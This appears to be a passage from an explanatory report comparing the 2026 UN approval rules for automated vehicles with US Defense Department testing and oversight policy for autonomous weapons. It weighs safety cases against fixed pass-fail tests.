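On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two sets of rules that combine most of these methods. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries in the 1998 agreement, and UN Regulation No. 185 is for those in the 1958 agreement. An AFP report in The Korea Herald describes the two sets as identical. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on its version, all in favour. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted for the 1998 version.

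A manufacturer first needs a safety management system, meaning the people and procedures it uses to find and control risks from design until the last vehicle leaves service. Sidley reports that the draft requires periodic independent audits of this system, internal and external. The manufacturer then tests the vehicle in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, using test environments that meet the credibility requirements, and presents the results in a safety case. The authority assesses the case and can run confirmatory tests. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report serious events quickly and wider trends periodically. Each vehicle also records safety data for investigators.

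Confirmatory tests can expose a badly exaggerated claim but can't measure a low failure rate. If an authority picks 30 scenarios at random from those the manufacturer claims its vehicle can handle, a vehicle that fails one in ten has a 4 per cent chance of passing all 30, while one that fails one in 100 has a 74 per cent chance. The draft global text also leaves these tests up to each country, which the carmakers' group criticises as unpredictable.

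Regulation No. 185 takes effect in January 2027, as soon as the six-month objection period in the United Nations notice ends, unless at least 13 of the 62 members object. A UN official quoted in the AFP report expected the rules to take effect that month, but UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave roughly one month.

Regulation No. 26 has no equivalent date. According to NHTSA, the forum's vote itself establishes a global regulation, and each country decides the rest. The earlier date of one month matches neither text.

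The rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass-fail tests, a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). A fixed test suits a brake because any laboratory can repeat the same stop from the same speed. It suits a driving system less well because a motorway lorry and a town shuttle need different tests, and a short published list would cover a tiny part of what either will encounter. Manufacturers could also tune their software to the list, much as Volkswagen did with emissions tests.

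Regulators also lack agreed numbers for such tests. In a passage that the carmakers quote, NHTSA has said that the data, methods and metrics for performance standards don't yet exist. The UN text therefore states duties in words, such as the "competent and careful" driver standard and a rule that the system's driving must not cause a collision.

Much of the detail will come later. In March 2027, the forum may adopt its guidance on interpreting the rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the first applications under Regulation No. 185 could arrive before the guidance is final. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the drafting group has proposed at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029. China has told the forum that its national rules will add more detailed requirements.

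### US policy on autonomous weapons

The American military's process is different because the government both buys and approves the systems. The January 2023 version of its central policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Some types are exempt, such as operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

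The directive also requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or request input from the operator. This fallback rule is like the shuttle's but harder to design, because a weapon that has lost its data link can't request input, and stopping may leave the troops who relied on it undefended.

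The Department of Defense manual of December 2024 adds procedures for operational testing. Developers and testers share one set of test data, so that both measure the finished model in the same way, and testers withhold a second set from the developers. The withheld set must include examples unlike the training data, allow for erroneous inputs and grow over time. Withholding it does not help if developers and testers both misjudge how an enemy will behave.

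Under the manual, testing continues after delivery. Each programme needs a monitoring plan and a list of changes that will trigger new tests, such as a new sensor or a shift in the threat. Testers have to support automatic alerts, ways to disengage a misbehaving system, and ways to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version isn't always safe, because it may have a weakness the enemy already knows.

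The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook contains nonbinding advice on testing during development. In it, the department recommends assurance cases, its name for arguments of this kind, and "task-based certifications", under which an authority could approve a drone for delivering supplies but not for attacks. The guidebook still lists Directive 3000.09 among the policies testers must follow.

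Like the UN rules, the manual leaves most pass marks open, and each programme chooses its own measures. CNAS considers this a weakness and recommends turning broad principles such as "equitability" into figures that testers can check. It also recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't overlook "hidden AI".

Flexible rules need people who can challenge a programme's choices, and the Pentagon has had fewer of them since it cut its operational testing office in 2025. The manual lets that office approve exceptions for the programmes it oversees. With fewer staff, the office may refuse exceptions it can't examine, or it may approve them too easily, which seems more likely when commanders want the weapons quickly.

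### Whether flexible approval is stricter than fixed tests

Supporters of the UN approach say it requires more of manufacturers than a fixed test, which ends when the vehicle passes. A safety case must cover every reasonably foreseeable situation in the vehicle's operating conditions and remain true after each update. Richard Damm, who chairs the UN working party behind the rules, told AFP that they are "not a compromise on safety". AAMVA, which represents American vehicle licensing officials, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones (AAMVA, 2026).

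The carmakers' complaints support the view that the rules are demanding. Their group says manufacturers face an "infinite test space" because nobody has defined how many scenarios are enough. It also points out that no driving system can be guaranteed never to cause a collision, and that extensive paperwork could slow safety improvements.

But the same group argues, as the critics mainly do, that rules about a company's procedures don't set a minimum level of safety. A manufacturer with excellent procedures can still build a poor vehicle. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, from the German trade press, calls the requirements for driving skill modest. The minimum then depends on the authority that assesses the safety case, and the carmakers say that no country yet has the technical capacity to do this in the depth the rules expect. Under the 1958 agreement, countries accept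 each other's approvals, so a manufacturer could apply to the least demanding authority.

American law sharpens the conflict because federal vehicle standards must be objective and manufacturers certify their own vehicles without prior approval. The Alliance therefore wants any American safety-case rule to rely on documents and audits rather than approval before sale. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its own rules. NHTSA is meanwhile working on exemptions from existing standards and, in its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), asks for views on how to handle them for commercial services.

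Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make such rules more concrete. Lawmakers can demand particular metrics and checklists, or they can define "safety" and "risk" more precisely. The public seems to like the first approach. In a Consumer Reports survey of American adults, 79 per cent supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test would be easy to understand and would catch very poor systems, but a manufacturer could pass it by training its network on the test's mannequins, without making the network better at detecting real people.

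Consumer Reports wants manufacturers both to meet fixed standards and to submit a safety case, which looks better than relying on either alone. Even a weak authority can enforce fixed tests, and the safety case covers what they leave out. For the town's shuttle, the council could require a demonstration to its own inspectors that the vehicle can stop for a child 12 metres away on a wet road, and ask an outside engineer to look for flaws in the rest of the safety case. If the council can't afford the engineer, it should limit the shuttle to fewer streets and lower speeds.
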